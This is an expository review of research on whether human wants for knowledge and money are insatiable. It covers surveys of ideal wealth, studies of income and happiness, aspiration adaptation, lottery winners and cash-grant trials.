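Answers can also create questions. Someone who learns that the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population may wonder what happened to wages, a question they could not have asked before. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of facts. Ten facts make 45 pairs and 20 facts make 190, and each pair might raise a question about how they are related.

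Whether a curious person ever runs out of questions depends on *q*, the average number of new questions each answer raises. If *q* is below 1, someone who starts with *N* questions and pursues them all will need about *N*/(1 − *q*) answers. Starting from ten questions, that is 20 answers if *q* = 0.5 and 100 if *q* = 0.9. If *q* is 1 or more, the questions will not normally run out. *q* is near zero for a train timetable but may easily exceed 1 for history or biology. A person's appetite for knowledge can therefore continue without end even though every answer fully satisfies them, much as Marshall's buyer has a limit for tea but not for the variety of things to buy.

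The formula assumes that people pursue every question, but they do not. Lydon-Staley, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Hunters, busybodies and the knowledge network building associated with deprivation curiosity*, followed 149 people as they browsed Wikipedia over 21 days. People who described themselves as bothered by gaps in their knowledge moved between more closely related topics than others did, and returned more often to topics they had already visited. They look more like people trying to complete something, but three weeks is too short to see whether they would have finished.

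People also turn down some knowledge. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, asked representative samples in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about future events in their lives. Between 85% and 90% did not want to know about negative events, such as when their partner would die, and 40% to 70% did not want to know about positive ones, such as the sex of an unborn child. Only 1% wanted to know about every event. Most of these people declined because they expected the answer to cause distress or spoil a surprise, not because they had already learned enough about their futures.

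## Surveys of how much people want and how happy money makes them

People are unreliable at predicting how they will feel after a large gain, but researchers can still ask them whether they would stop at some amount if they could have more money without giving anything up. Other surveys compare the happiness of people with different incomes. The two sets of results seem to conflict, because most people name a limit to the money they want, yet happiness keeps rising with income well beyond ordinary levels.

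### Choosing a prize for an ideal life

Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not they could achieve it, and to say how much money they would want in it. People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the lottery was meant to keep people from choosing a small sum only because they pictured the long hours or risky investments that a large one would take. The prizes were all equally likely and rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

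Anyone whose wish for money had no limit should have chosen the $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% of people did, depending on the country. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

The people who chose the top prize tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they valued power, success and independence more. Gender, education and social standing made little difference, and neither did a country's level of economic development. The top prize was more popular in countries where people accept inequality more readily and focus more on group life. Almost 40% chose it in Indonesia, but fewer than 20% in the United Kingdom. China has both of these cultural traits, but Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* reports that few people there had unlimited wants. People who chose the top prize were also more likely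 to say they would use the money to help others, but they ranked helping no higher among their values than anyone else did.

### What the choice of prize can show

The clearest test of whether people want more is to offer it to them for free, and the lottery comes close to that. But nobody won any money, so respondents could look modest without giving any up. Some may also have turned down $100 billion because they feared kidnappers or begging relatives, not because a smaller sum would buy everything they wanted. Conversely, a person who took the top prize might have stopped at $200 billion if offered more, or might have planned to give most of the prize away.

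The fixed options make the answers imprecise. Someone whose ideal life would cost $30 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million. People with no clear idea of what they wanted may also have chosen $10 million because it was near the middle, the fourth of eight prizes.

Ten million dollars is far more than most people have, although Bain describes most people's ideal lives as "quite moderate". Spread over 40 years, it comes to $250,000 a year before any interest. In a large sample of working Americans, whose incomes closely matched the census, only about 9% of households earned that much. Most people who want $10 million will never have it. The survey is good evidence that most people can imagine having enough money, but weaker evidence that they will ever have it, especially if their idea of enough rises as they get richer.

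### Easterlin's list of ten goods

Some economists responded that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked evidence for insatiable wants. Richard Easterlin had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people reported which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The goods included a vacation home, a second car, nice clothes and travel. As incomes rose, people acquired more of the goods but still wanted about two more than they had. In *An Economist's Lessons on Happiness* (2021), Easterlin concluded that what people want increases by the same amount as what they have, which would mean that they never have as much as they want.

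Bain objects that Easterlin's analyses used selected parts of the data, such as one age group in one year. Some used education as a stand-in for income, although respondents had reported their incomes, and some treated statistically insignificant results as findings. When Bain and Bongiorno analysed the full data on 11,865 people, about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, though the share grew between the 1970s and the 1990s.

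Bain says journals have resisted publishing this reanalysis. Editors and reviewers argued that insatiability is a foundation of economics, so only very strong evidence could overturn it. Bain and Bongiorno replied that nobody had shown them strong evidence for insatiability, which seems fair.

Reviewers also objected that ten goods cannot cover everything people want. Bain and Bongiorno answered that journals had accepted the same list from Easterlin, and that the questions about wealth did not depend on it. The objection still has some force, because a person who owns nine of the ten goods can report wanting only one more. Richer people would therefore report fewer unfulfilled wants even if they had begun to want a boat, which might not be on the list. The answers about wealth are harder to dismiss, because money can buy whatever the list leaves out. However, someone who doesn't think of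 a lot of money as part of the good life might still accept a raise. The full data remove much of the support for Easterlin's constant gap, but they do not show how one person's wants change as they get richer.

### What a logarithmic relation means

Researchers distinguish life evaluation, which is how people judge their lives as a whole, from emotional wellbeing, which is how they feel from day to day. They often find that both rise with the logarithm of income, which means that each doubling of income brings the same gain. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 therefore brings the same gain as going from $500,000 to $1 million. The richer person needs ten times as many extra dollars to get it, so each of those dollars adds a tenth as much on average.

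Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, justify using the logarithm of income by Weber's law, the rule that people perceive a change in proportion to what is already there. A $100 raise means less to a financial executive than to someone on the minimum wage, but a doubling of income might affect them similarly. On a graph of income in plain dollars, such as the one in Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?*, the curve bends and seems to level off. Kahneman and Deaton warn that people often mistake this bend for a point beyond which money stops mattering.

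A logarithmic curve never reaches a point of enough, but each doubling of income takes more dollars than the last. Five doublings take an income from $50,000 to $1.6 million, and another five take it to about $51 million.

Bain and Bongiorno's prizes increased tenfold at each step. Someone who valued money logarithmically would gain as much by moving from $10 million to $100 million as from $1 million to $10 million, and should have chosen the top prize. In most countries, the majority stopped at least four steps below it. Unless they were being modest or feared the side effects of a fortune, they did not value money logarithmically all the way up to the top prize.

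### The dispute over a plateau

Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. They measured emotional wellbeing with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry, and life evaluation by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. People with household incomes above $120,000 placed themselves 0.23 steps higher than those earning $90,000 to $120,000, but the two groups did not differ reliably in emotional wellbeing. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that emotional wellbeing stops improving at about $75,000, the midpoint of the bracket just below these two.

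Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, looked for a plateau in life evaluation among 155 countries and found none. Life evaluation rose with the logarithm of national income per head, and rose more steeply among countries above $15,000 than among those below it. They also examined a December 2007 Gallup poll of 1,014 Americans, in which 35% of people with household incomes under $10,000 said they were very happy, compared with 60% at $100,000 to $150,000 and 83% at $250,000 to $500,000. Everyone above $500,000 said so, but there were only eight of them. But Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, allowed for lasting differences between countries and found that life satisfaction rose with national income up to about $15,000 per head and then flattened.

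Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, tested the plateau in emotional wellbeing. He used phone prompts at random moments to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and collected 1.7 million answers. Wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income as steeply above $80,000 as below it. On his figures, doubling an income went with a rise of about 0.08 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between people. Killingsworth suggested that the earlier yes-or-no questions had left no room to record improvement, because well over 80% of the answers from people with higher incomes were already the most positive possible.

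Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at the same happiness percentile in different income brackets. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level that 15% of people in a bracket fall below. The table converts the results into the gain in happiness that goes with a doubling of income, in points on a 100-point scale.

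| Rank of happiness | Gain per doubling up to $100,000 | Gain per doubling above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15th percentile | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 25th percentile | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 35th percentile | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The plateau appeared only among the unhappiest 15% to 20%. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000. The researchers concluded that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness rather than happiness, much as a very easy memory test can detect dementia but cannot rank people with normal memories.

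Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that even the unhappy reach a plateau at $100,000. The joint analysis took that threshold from the 2010 study and allowed happiness to jump there, and the fitted line for the unhappiest people did jump upwards. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, without a preset threshold, he found no strong evidence that it flattens. There was too little data above $200,000 to tell what happens there.

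Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead chose the threshold that best fitted the same data. It fell between $175,000 and $250,000, and happiness was flat above it for both happy and unhappy people. But only three of the 15 income brackets lie above $200,000, and Bennedsen's model also allows happiness to jump at the threshold. He calls for more research before drawing a definite conclusion. These data are therefore evidence against a general plateau at $75,000 or $100,000, but they cannot rule one out at $200,000.

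The link between income and daily feelings is weak, whatever its shape. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites studies of American and German survey data that found no relation between income and daily happiness.

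### Millionaires and the Forbes 400

The phone data include few people with very high incomes. In *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (2024), Killingsworth compared more than 33,000 working Americans with millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, both surveyed in earlier studies. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of his business school, people with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes. BNN Bloomberg reports in *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) that the wealthy were also significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year.

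The evidence on people on the Forbes list is old and limited. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, who studied millionaires, knew of only one earlier sample, from 1983. It comes from *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (1985), for which Diener, Horwitz and Emmons wrote to 100 people on the list, each worth at least $125 million, and 49 replied. They also wrote to 100 people picked from telephone directories in the same areas, and 62 replied.

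| Measure | Forbes list | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time happy | 77% | 62% |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 6) | 4.77 | 3.70 |
| Positive feelings (0 to 24) | 15.35 | 13.97 |
| Negative feelings (0 to 24) | 4.92 | 7.65 |
| Average age | 66 | 46 |

The difference in positive feelings was not statistically significant. On another measure of happiness, 37% of the wealthy scored below the average of the comparison group. One man who had made an enormous fortune himself could not remember ever being happy. The wealthy were 20 years older on average, and contented people may have been more willing to reply.

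Even if money caused the whole difference in life satisfaction, the gain per dollar was very small. The comparison group had an average family income of $36,000, while most people on the list probably received more than $10 million a year. Going from $36,000 to $10 million takes about eight doublings of income, so the difference of roughly one point works out to about 0.13 points per doubling.

Comparing the very rich with everyone else also cannot show at what level of wealth between them happiness rises. Macmillan Learning describes a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries, in which wealth above $1 million barely predicted happiness. Happiness may plateau at that level, or the gain may be too small to notice. If each doubling of wealth adds 0.13 points, as a doubling of income does, the three doublings from $1 million to $8 million would add only about 0.4 points, which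 is easy to miss among the other differences between people.

### Why correlation limits the conclusion

These income comparisons are all between different people, so they cannot show what would happen to one person who became richer. For example, cheerful or healthy people may earn more. In Killingsworth's phone study, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and emotional wellbeing. Money may give people control, but people who already feel in control may also be better at making money. Kahneman and Deaton add that the pleasure of a raise is likely to fade as people adapt to it.

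Richer people may also be happier partly because they have more than those around them. If so, raising everyone's income would increase happiness much less than the curve suggests. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reviews evidence of this in whole countries. Richer countries are happier at any one time, but in data on up to 123 countries, those whose economies grew faster over the long run did not become reliably happier. Nigeria's national income more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

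Stevenson and Wolfers cite their own studies, in which happiness rose as countries' economies grew. O'Connor replies that research on short periods mostly captures recessions and recoveries, when happiness falls and rises with income, and provides little evidence about lasting growth. The objection is reasonable, but long-run comparisons have a similar weakness, because much else changes in a country over decades. Growth may also bring pollution or weaken social ties, which could hide a real benefit from income.

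People can also be satisfied with very little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* describes surveys of communities, many of them Indigenous, where people had little monetary income but often said they were very satisfied with their lives. Some of these communities scored about as high as the wealthiest countries. The logarithmic curve may therefore describe how satisfaction varies with income within societies where people need money for most things, rather than how much money a person needs to be satisfied.

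## Studies of how aspirations rise after success

Around 1930, psychologists began to study directly whether people's idea of enough rises when they get more, using games and puzzles instead of money. In Kurt Lewin's laboratory in Berlin, Tamara Dembo and Ferdinand Hoppe watched what people did after reaching or missing a goal they had set for themselves.

### Setting the next goal

In a typical experiment, a person repeats a task, such as throwing at a target, and says before each round what score they are aiming for. Psychologists call that score the level of aspiration, and the person treats it as the line between success and failure. Someone who has just scored 6 might aim for 8 and then count a 7 as a failure, although it is better than their last score.

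Later experimenters used arithmetic problems, college courses and sport. According to the 1951 survey *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies*, some controlled who succeeded by giving participants fictitious scores set in advance.

People usually raised their goal after a success and lowered it after a failure, though some kept it the same or moved it in the opposite direction. Most increases were small. Lewin observed that a successful person typically sets the next goal somewhat but not far above the last achievement.

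Other people's results also mattered. Sherif (1951) cites a 1944 review by Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears, which found that people judge their own performance within a frame of reference. Sherif also describes an English hospital study in which anxious and depressed patients behaved as if they had been compared with a superior group, although nobody had given them a group standard.

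These experiments are the clearest demonstration that success can raise a person's target, but they are weak evidence that it strengthens desire. A player who scores 9 may aim for 10 because it now looks possible, not because they want points more than before. Players also give up almost nothing by aiming higher in a game.

### An equation for adaptation

Lewin and his colleagues' work led to a model in which a person's next aspiration depends on the previous one and on how far the latest result exceeded or missed it. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* found both influences outside the laboratory. The simplest version is

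new aspiration = old aspiration + *k* × (latest outcome − old aspiration),

where *k* is the fraction of the distance that the aspiration covers in each period. Satisfaction is the gap between the outcome and the aspiration.

If *k* is one half and a person used to an income of 100 starts to earn 140, the gap is 40 at first. The aspiration then rises to 120, 130 and 135, so the gap shrinks to 20, 10 and 5. To keep the gap at 40, the person's income would have to rise by another 20 each period, to 160, 180 and then 200.

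The aspiration may also catch up with only part of a gain. In the last row of the table, it is assumed to move half the remaining distance each period towards 116, which is 40% of the way from the old income to the new one.

| Case | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income stays at 140, full adaptation | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Income rises by 20 each period, full adaptation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
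| Income stays at 140, partial adaptation | 40 | 32 | 28 | 26 | 24 |

If people adapt only partly to a raise, some of its benefit is permanent, but if they adapt fully, only an income that keeps rising brings lasting satisfaction. Whether money can make people lastingly more satisfied therefore depends more on how much their aspirations rise than on how quickly.

### Income aspirations in Switzerland

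In *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, Stutzer (2003) used interviews with Swiss residents from 1992 to 1994 to estimate how far aspirations rise. The interviewers asked people what monthly household income they would consider "sufficient" in their circumstances and how satisfied they were with their lives on a scale from 1 to 10.

A 10% higher income went with a 4.2% higher aspiration, meaning the income a household called sufficient. At that rate, a household with twice the income of another would have an aspiration about 34% higher. A second Swiss survey asked people for the minimum income they needed, and a 10% higher income in one year went with a 4.5% higher stated minimum the next.

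People with higher aspirations were less satisfied than others with the same income. According to Stutzer's figures, doubling someone's income while their aspiration stayed the same would raise their life satisfaction by about 0.30 points. The higher aspiration that usually accompanies a doubled income would reduce that gain by about 0.11 points, to nearly 0.19. In earlier Dutch research, the estimated loss was larger, at about 60% of the expected benefit of a raise.

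Richer neighbours raised aspirations too. Where the average income in the community was 10% higher, people's own aspirations were 1.9% higher. The effect was 2.3% among people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% among the rest, which suggests that the higher rents and other living costs in rich places are not the whole explanation.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different people at one time. Someone who underestimates their income may also underestimate what they need, and anxious people may both want more and feel less satisfied. Stutzer did find signs of change over time, since people who had recently been much better off had higher aspirations than their present income would predict. Aspirations seemed to rise faster after an improvement than they fell after a setback, so someone who gains money and then loses it may feel worse off for some time than if they had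 never had it.

The average household in the survey had 5,653 francs a month and considered 4,422 sufficient. These figures do not fit the idea that people always set their target just above what they have, although most people probably did not mean by "sufficient" that they would turn down more.

### Lottery winners on the treadmill

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called full adaptation the "hedonic treadmill", which became its best-known name. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested for it in 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average. A comparison group of 22 people from the same areas averaged 3.82, and the difference was not statistically significant. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group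 in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

This study was too small to show that a fortune makes no lasting difference, though people often cite it as proof. With 22 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, far larger than most studies of money and happiness find. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won, and the comparison group may have differed from them in other ways. The researchers also interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents, who averaged 2.96, well below the others, so they had clearly not adapted completely.

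Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini ran a much stronger test in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with players who had had the same chance of winning. The large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The survey also asked about satisfaction with personal finances, home and friends, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Much of the lasting gain seems to have come through winners' satisfaction with their finances.

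The two studies conflict less than their reputations suggest. Brickman's team asked about happiness, and the effect on happiness in the Swedish study was also small. People asked to judge their lives may think of the mortgage they no longer have, while their daily mood depends more on sleep, work and company. Partial adaptation would also fit the results, because the first pleasure of winning could fade substantially and still leave winners more satisfied than before. The Swedish result does count against a hedonic treadmill that cancels every gain, at least for how people judge their lives. Neither study measured whether the winners wanted another prize.

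### Why a moving target might be useful

Adaptation is puzzling if it spoils people's pleasure in what they have. Rayo and Becker proposed that people adapt because a moving benchmark helps a forager choose between options. In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan tested a similar idea with simulated agents that had to find food by trial and error on a 49-square grid.

An agent scored 1 point for each step it spent on the food, but it learned from an internal reward. The researchers could build this reward from three parts: the points themselves, the points minus the agent's learned expectation, and the points minus a fixed aspiration level. They treated the internal reward as a rough stand-in for happiness. The table gives the average scores of the best agents of each type.

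| What the agent learned from | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Points compared with expectations | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Points compared with an aspiration level | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

A simpler world of four squares shows why comparison helped. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives an internal reward of −0.95. Every square the agent has visited without finding food then looks worse than one it has not tried, so it keeps exploring. When the food moved, the agent that learned from points alone was slow to leave the old food square, which it had come to value at about 100. The agent with both comparisons valued that square at about 1 and soon left.

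In one test, agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs drifted at random, and those whose aspiration level kept rising did best. Their aspiration level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, and they collected 34,609 points on average, compared with 32,220 for agents with no aspiration level and 30,880 for agents with a fixed one. Although they scored highest, these agents became steadily less satisfied because their internal reward fell over time.

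That test favoured rising aspirations because the best of ten drifting payoffs tends to get higher with time. Different rules did better in other settings. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, agents with a fixed aspiration sometimes began to avoid the food, and lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through their lives improved their scores. When ten options were nearly the same, comparison made the agents dissatisfied without helping them choose. Dubey and colleagues also set each agent's aspiration level themselves, after searching for the values that scored best, whereas Lewin's subjects raised their own targets because they had succeeded. The simulations give a reason why evolution might have favoured aspirations that change, but for the same reason aspirations should have been able to fall as readily as rise.

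### Greed and short-lived pride

Averages may hide people whose targets move much further than most people's. Psychologists define greed as wanting to acquire more and being dissatisfied at never having enough, and measure it with statements such as "It doesn't matter how much I have. I'm never completely satisfied." In an earlier experiment that Hoyer and colleagues cite, greedier people worked longer and gave up leisure even when they could not consume what they earned.

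*Pride drives cycle of greed, according to new psychology study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research by Eric Mercadante and Jessica Tracy, who proposed that greedy people buy things partly to feel proud. In one study, 400 American adults reported how they felt about a recent non-essential purchase when they got it and again up to four weeks later. In another, 346 students did the same one and two weeks after buying something. The largest study followed people for a week, and 1,082 of them made a suitable purchase. Greedier people felt more pride when they first acquired something, but it faded quickly.

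In further studies reported in *How does it feel to be greedy?*, Mercadante found that greedy people were no worse than others at predicting their feelings, so unusually poor predictions of how long the pleasure will last do not seem to be why they keep buying. Gifts made them as proud as things they had bought. Personal achievements did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that having something new mattered, rather than having earned it.

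However, some of the quick decline may reflect the higher starting point, since a stronger feeling can decline more. The idea that faded pride leads people to buy again is also an inference. Researchers could test it by checking whether people buy again sooner when their pride in the last purchase fades faster.

Greed does not always go with unhappiness either. In Hoyer and colleagues' Dutch sample, greedier people were slightly less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.14), even though their households earned slightly more. But *How Do Profiles of Greed Map onto Multifaceted Well-Being?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 586 Chinese university students and found that greedier students reported more satisfying, meaningful and interesting lives. Most of the students were women studying education, so the result may not hold for other groups. Even so, it makes it risky to infer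 that contented people have stopped wanting more.

### Whether a moving target counts as insatiability

A person who has fully adapted to an income of 140 is as satisfied as they were at 100, when they may have been quite content. They have a reason to seek another raise only if they miss the extra satisfaction or now regard 140 as too little. The adaptation equation can't show whether either is true, because its aspiration level is the income at which satisfaction is zero, not the income at which people stop wanting more. Another unit of income always adds to the gap between income and aspiration, even for someone far above their aspiration.

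If people do stop when they reach their aspiration, whether they get there depends on how much it rises with each gain. Suppose a household earns 4,000 francs a month and considers 5,000 sufficient. If its aspiration rises by 4.2% for every 10% rise in income, as in Stutzer's data, its income will catch up with its aspiration at about 5,900 francs. If its neighbours' incomes rise at the same rate and the two effects add up, it will catch up at about 7,100.

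The Swiss figures suggest that most people's idea of a sufficient income rises too slowly to make their wish for it insatiable. The income they would call very good might rise faster, and so might the targets of the greediest people, who say no amount completely satisfies them.

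## Lottery wins, cash grants and daily earning targets

If people's idea of a sufficient income rises more slowly than their income, a large enough windfall should raise their income above that level. They would then have little reason to keep working for money. Economists have tested this by following lottery winners and people who receive cash grants. They have also studied taxi drivers, who can decide each day when they have earned enough.

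### Why a windfall is a better test than a raise

A raise gives people a reason to work more and a reason to work less. They now give up more pay for each hour they take off, which encourages them to work longer. Economists call this the substitution effect. But they are also richer, so they can afford more time off, which is called the income effect. If someone's hours stay the same after a raise, the two effects may both be small, or both be large and cancel out. A windfall makes people richer without changing their hourly pay, so any fall in work is an income effect.

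The size of the income effect depends on how people value money. Suppose three people who work only for money each earn $36,000 a year, then start to receive a yearly windfall for life. The first wants $36,000 a year and no more. The second values both spending and free time logarithmically, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This person could earn $40,000 a year by working every available hour, and always spends nine tenths of the sum of that $40,000 and any windfall. The third values every extra dollar the same, however many they have.

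| How the person values money | Earnings with no windfall | Earnings with $10,000 a year | Earnings with $360,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough at $36,000 | $36,000 | $26,000 | $0 |
| Logarithm | $36,000 | $35,000 | $0 |
| Straight line | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |

For each dollar of the smaller windfall, a person who wants only a fixed amount of money earns a dollar less, a person with diminishing (logarithmic) returns earns 10 cents less, and a person who values every dollar equally earns the same as before. The larger windfall is less informative because the first two people both stop working, even though the second still wants more money.

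A person's point of enough may also be far above their present income. Someone who would be content with $200,000 a year might respond to a small prize much as the logarithmic person does, but stop working after a prize that took them past that level. A researcher looking for satiation should therefore check whether work falls sharply above a certain prize size.

### Swedish lottery winners

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) covers about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age. Some held savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest. Others had won a scratch-card game and drew their prize on a morning television show. The paper compares players who had the same chance of a large prize, such as account holders who had each won one prize in the same monthly draw. Nearly 1,500 prizes were worth at least a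 million kronor (about $140,000).

Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize. A prize of a million kronor, nearly six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income, lowered earnings by only about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the sample's average. Most of the fall came from shorter hours. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week for each million kronor, and their chance of having a job fell by about 2 percentage points.

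The average winner was almost 49 and had about 16 years left before the usual retirement age. Over that time, they would give up about 17 kronor of earnings for every 100 won, or about 9 after tax. People who already had enough would have given up close to 100. Cesarini and colleagues could fit their results fairly well with a model in which people value spending (above a small subsistence amount) and free time logarithmically. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that anyone has a point of enough.

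The researchers also found little sign of a threshold. They tested whether the effect of each krona on earnings changed at a million kronor. Larger prizes seemed to have slightly less effect per krona, though the difference was not statistically significant. If many winners had reached a point of enough in this range, larger prizes should have had more effect per krona. At the average rate, even a winner of 5 million kronor, nearly 30 years of median disposable income, would still earn about three quarters as much as before.

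However, the largest lump sum in the television draw was 5 million kronor, or about $700,000. Many people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey wanted $10 million for their ideal life, and the Swedish lotteries cannot show what people would do with that much.

Lottery wins are more informative about whether targets move. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower for more than ten years, whereas winners should have gone back to longer hours if their targets had risen to absorb the prize. In a 2015 draft, Cesarini and colleagues reported an even larger effect among younger winners after 20 years, about 2.5% of the prize a year, though this estimate was imprecise. Winners of large prizes also remained more satisfied with their lives.

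### American winners and the missing 40 cents

American winners seem to respond much more. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (2024), Golosov, Graber and colleagues compared the tax records of 90,731 people who had won at least $30,000 with those of people who won later. They found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced household earnings by about 50 cents.

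The American figure is nearly 50 times the Swedish 1.1% partly because the two are calculated differently. The Swedish figure is the yearly fall in earnings divided by the whole prize. The American figure is the yearly fall divided by what the household can spend from the prize in a year, assuming winners spread the money evenly until they are 80 and earn 2.5% interest. On that assumption, a 44-year-old who wins $100,000 can spend about $4,100 a year. Household earnings fell by about $2,300 a year for each $100,000 won, which is more than half of that $4,100.

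Golosov and colleagues recalculated the Swedish results to match their own measures.

| Yearly fall in earnings | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Household, before tax, per 100 won | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Household, before tax, per 1 of yearly windfall income | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Winner alone, after tax, per 1 of yearly windfall income | 0.14 | 0.41 |

On the same measure, Swedish households cut their earnings by about 40% less than American households did. The gap is wider after tax because Sweden's taxes and benefits absorb much of any fall in earnings. But taxes on wages do not explain the gap in the first two rows. That gap may reflect other differences between the countries or their lottery players, and Golosov and colleagues warn against applying one country's estimate to another.

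An older American study had seemed to agree with the low Swedish figure. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had won the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. In their preferred sample of 194 people, each extra dollar of prize money a year reduced earnings by about 11 cents, roughly 40 cents less than in the newer study.

Most of that difference comes from measurement. Imbens and his colleagues counted prizes before tax, although winners could spend only what remained. If Golosov and colleagues do the same, their estimate falls from 52 cents to 33. Leaving out the spouse's earnings lowers it to 24 cents. Imbens's team also assumed an interest rate of 10%, which makes a prize look like a larger yearly income. Using that rate lowers the estimate to 13 cents.

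In the American data, people who won between $30,000 and $300,000 reduced their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 won, while those who won over $1 million reduced theirs by less than $1. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that big winners respond less. Earnings can't fall below zero, so the ratio has to be small for very large prizes, even if every winner quits. The average winner earned about $35,000 before the win, and someone on that income who quits after winning $2 million gives up only $1.75 a year per $100 won.

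Each dollar of windfall income reduced earnings by 67 cents in households that were in the highest-earning quarter before the win, and by 31 cents in those in the lowest. Each hour off work cost the better-paid winners more dollars, so the larger drop does not mean that they were closer to having enough. Winners in the lowest quarter were more likely to stop work altogether.

### A thousand dollars a month

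Lottery players may differ from other people, and few of them are poor young adults. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of cash grants among 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month without conditions, and the others received $50 a month.

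According to the January 2026 revision of the study, household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents for each dollar received. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners' hours fell by about as much. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and their jobs were no better than those of the comparison group.

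Recipients used nearly all of the grant as it came, to buy more goods or work less. Because the grant was temporary, standard theory predicts that they would save most of it, spending only about $95 more a month if they spread the money over their whole lives. If they thought of it as ordinary monthly income, their response is close to the 31 cents among the poorest quarter of American lottery winners.

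The trial also helps test whether people's income targets rise. Recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the gain disappeared in the second and third. If it disappeared because they had come to want a higher income, they might have gone back to working more. Instead, the gap in work grew over much of the trial and narrowed only towards the end, when recipients began to look harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. These results are evidence against a target that rises fast enough to make people work as much as before within three years. They don't show whether anyone had enough, since an extra $12,000 a year still left most of these households with modest incomes.

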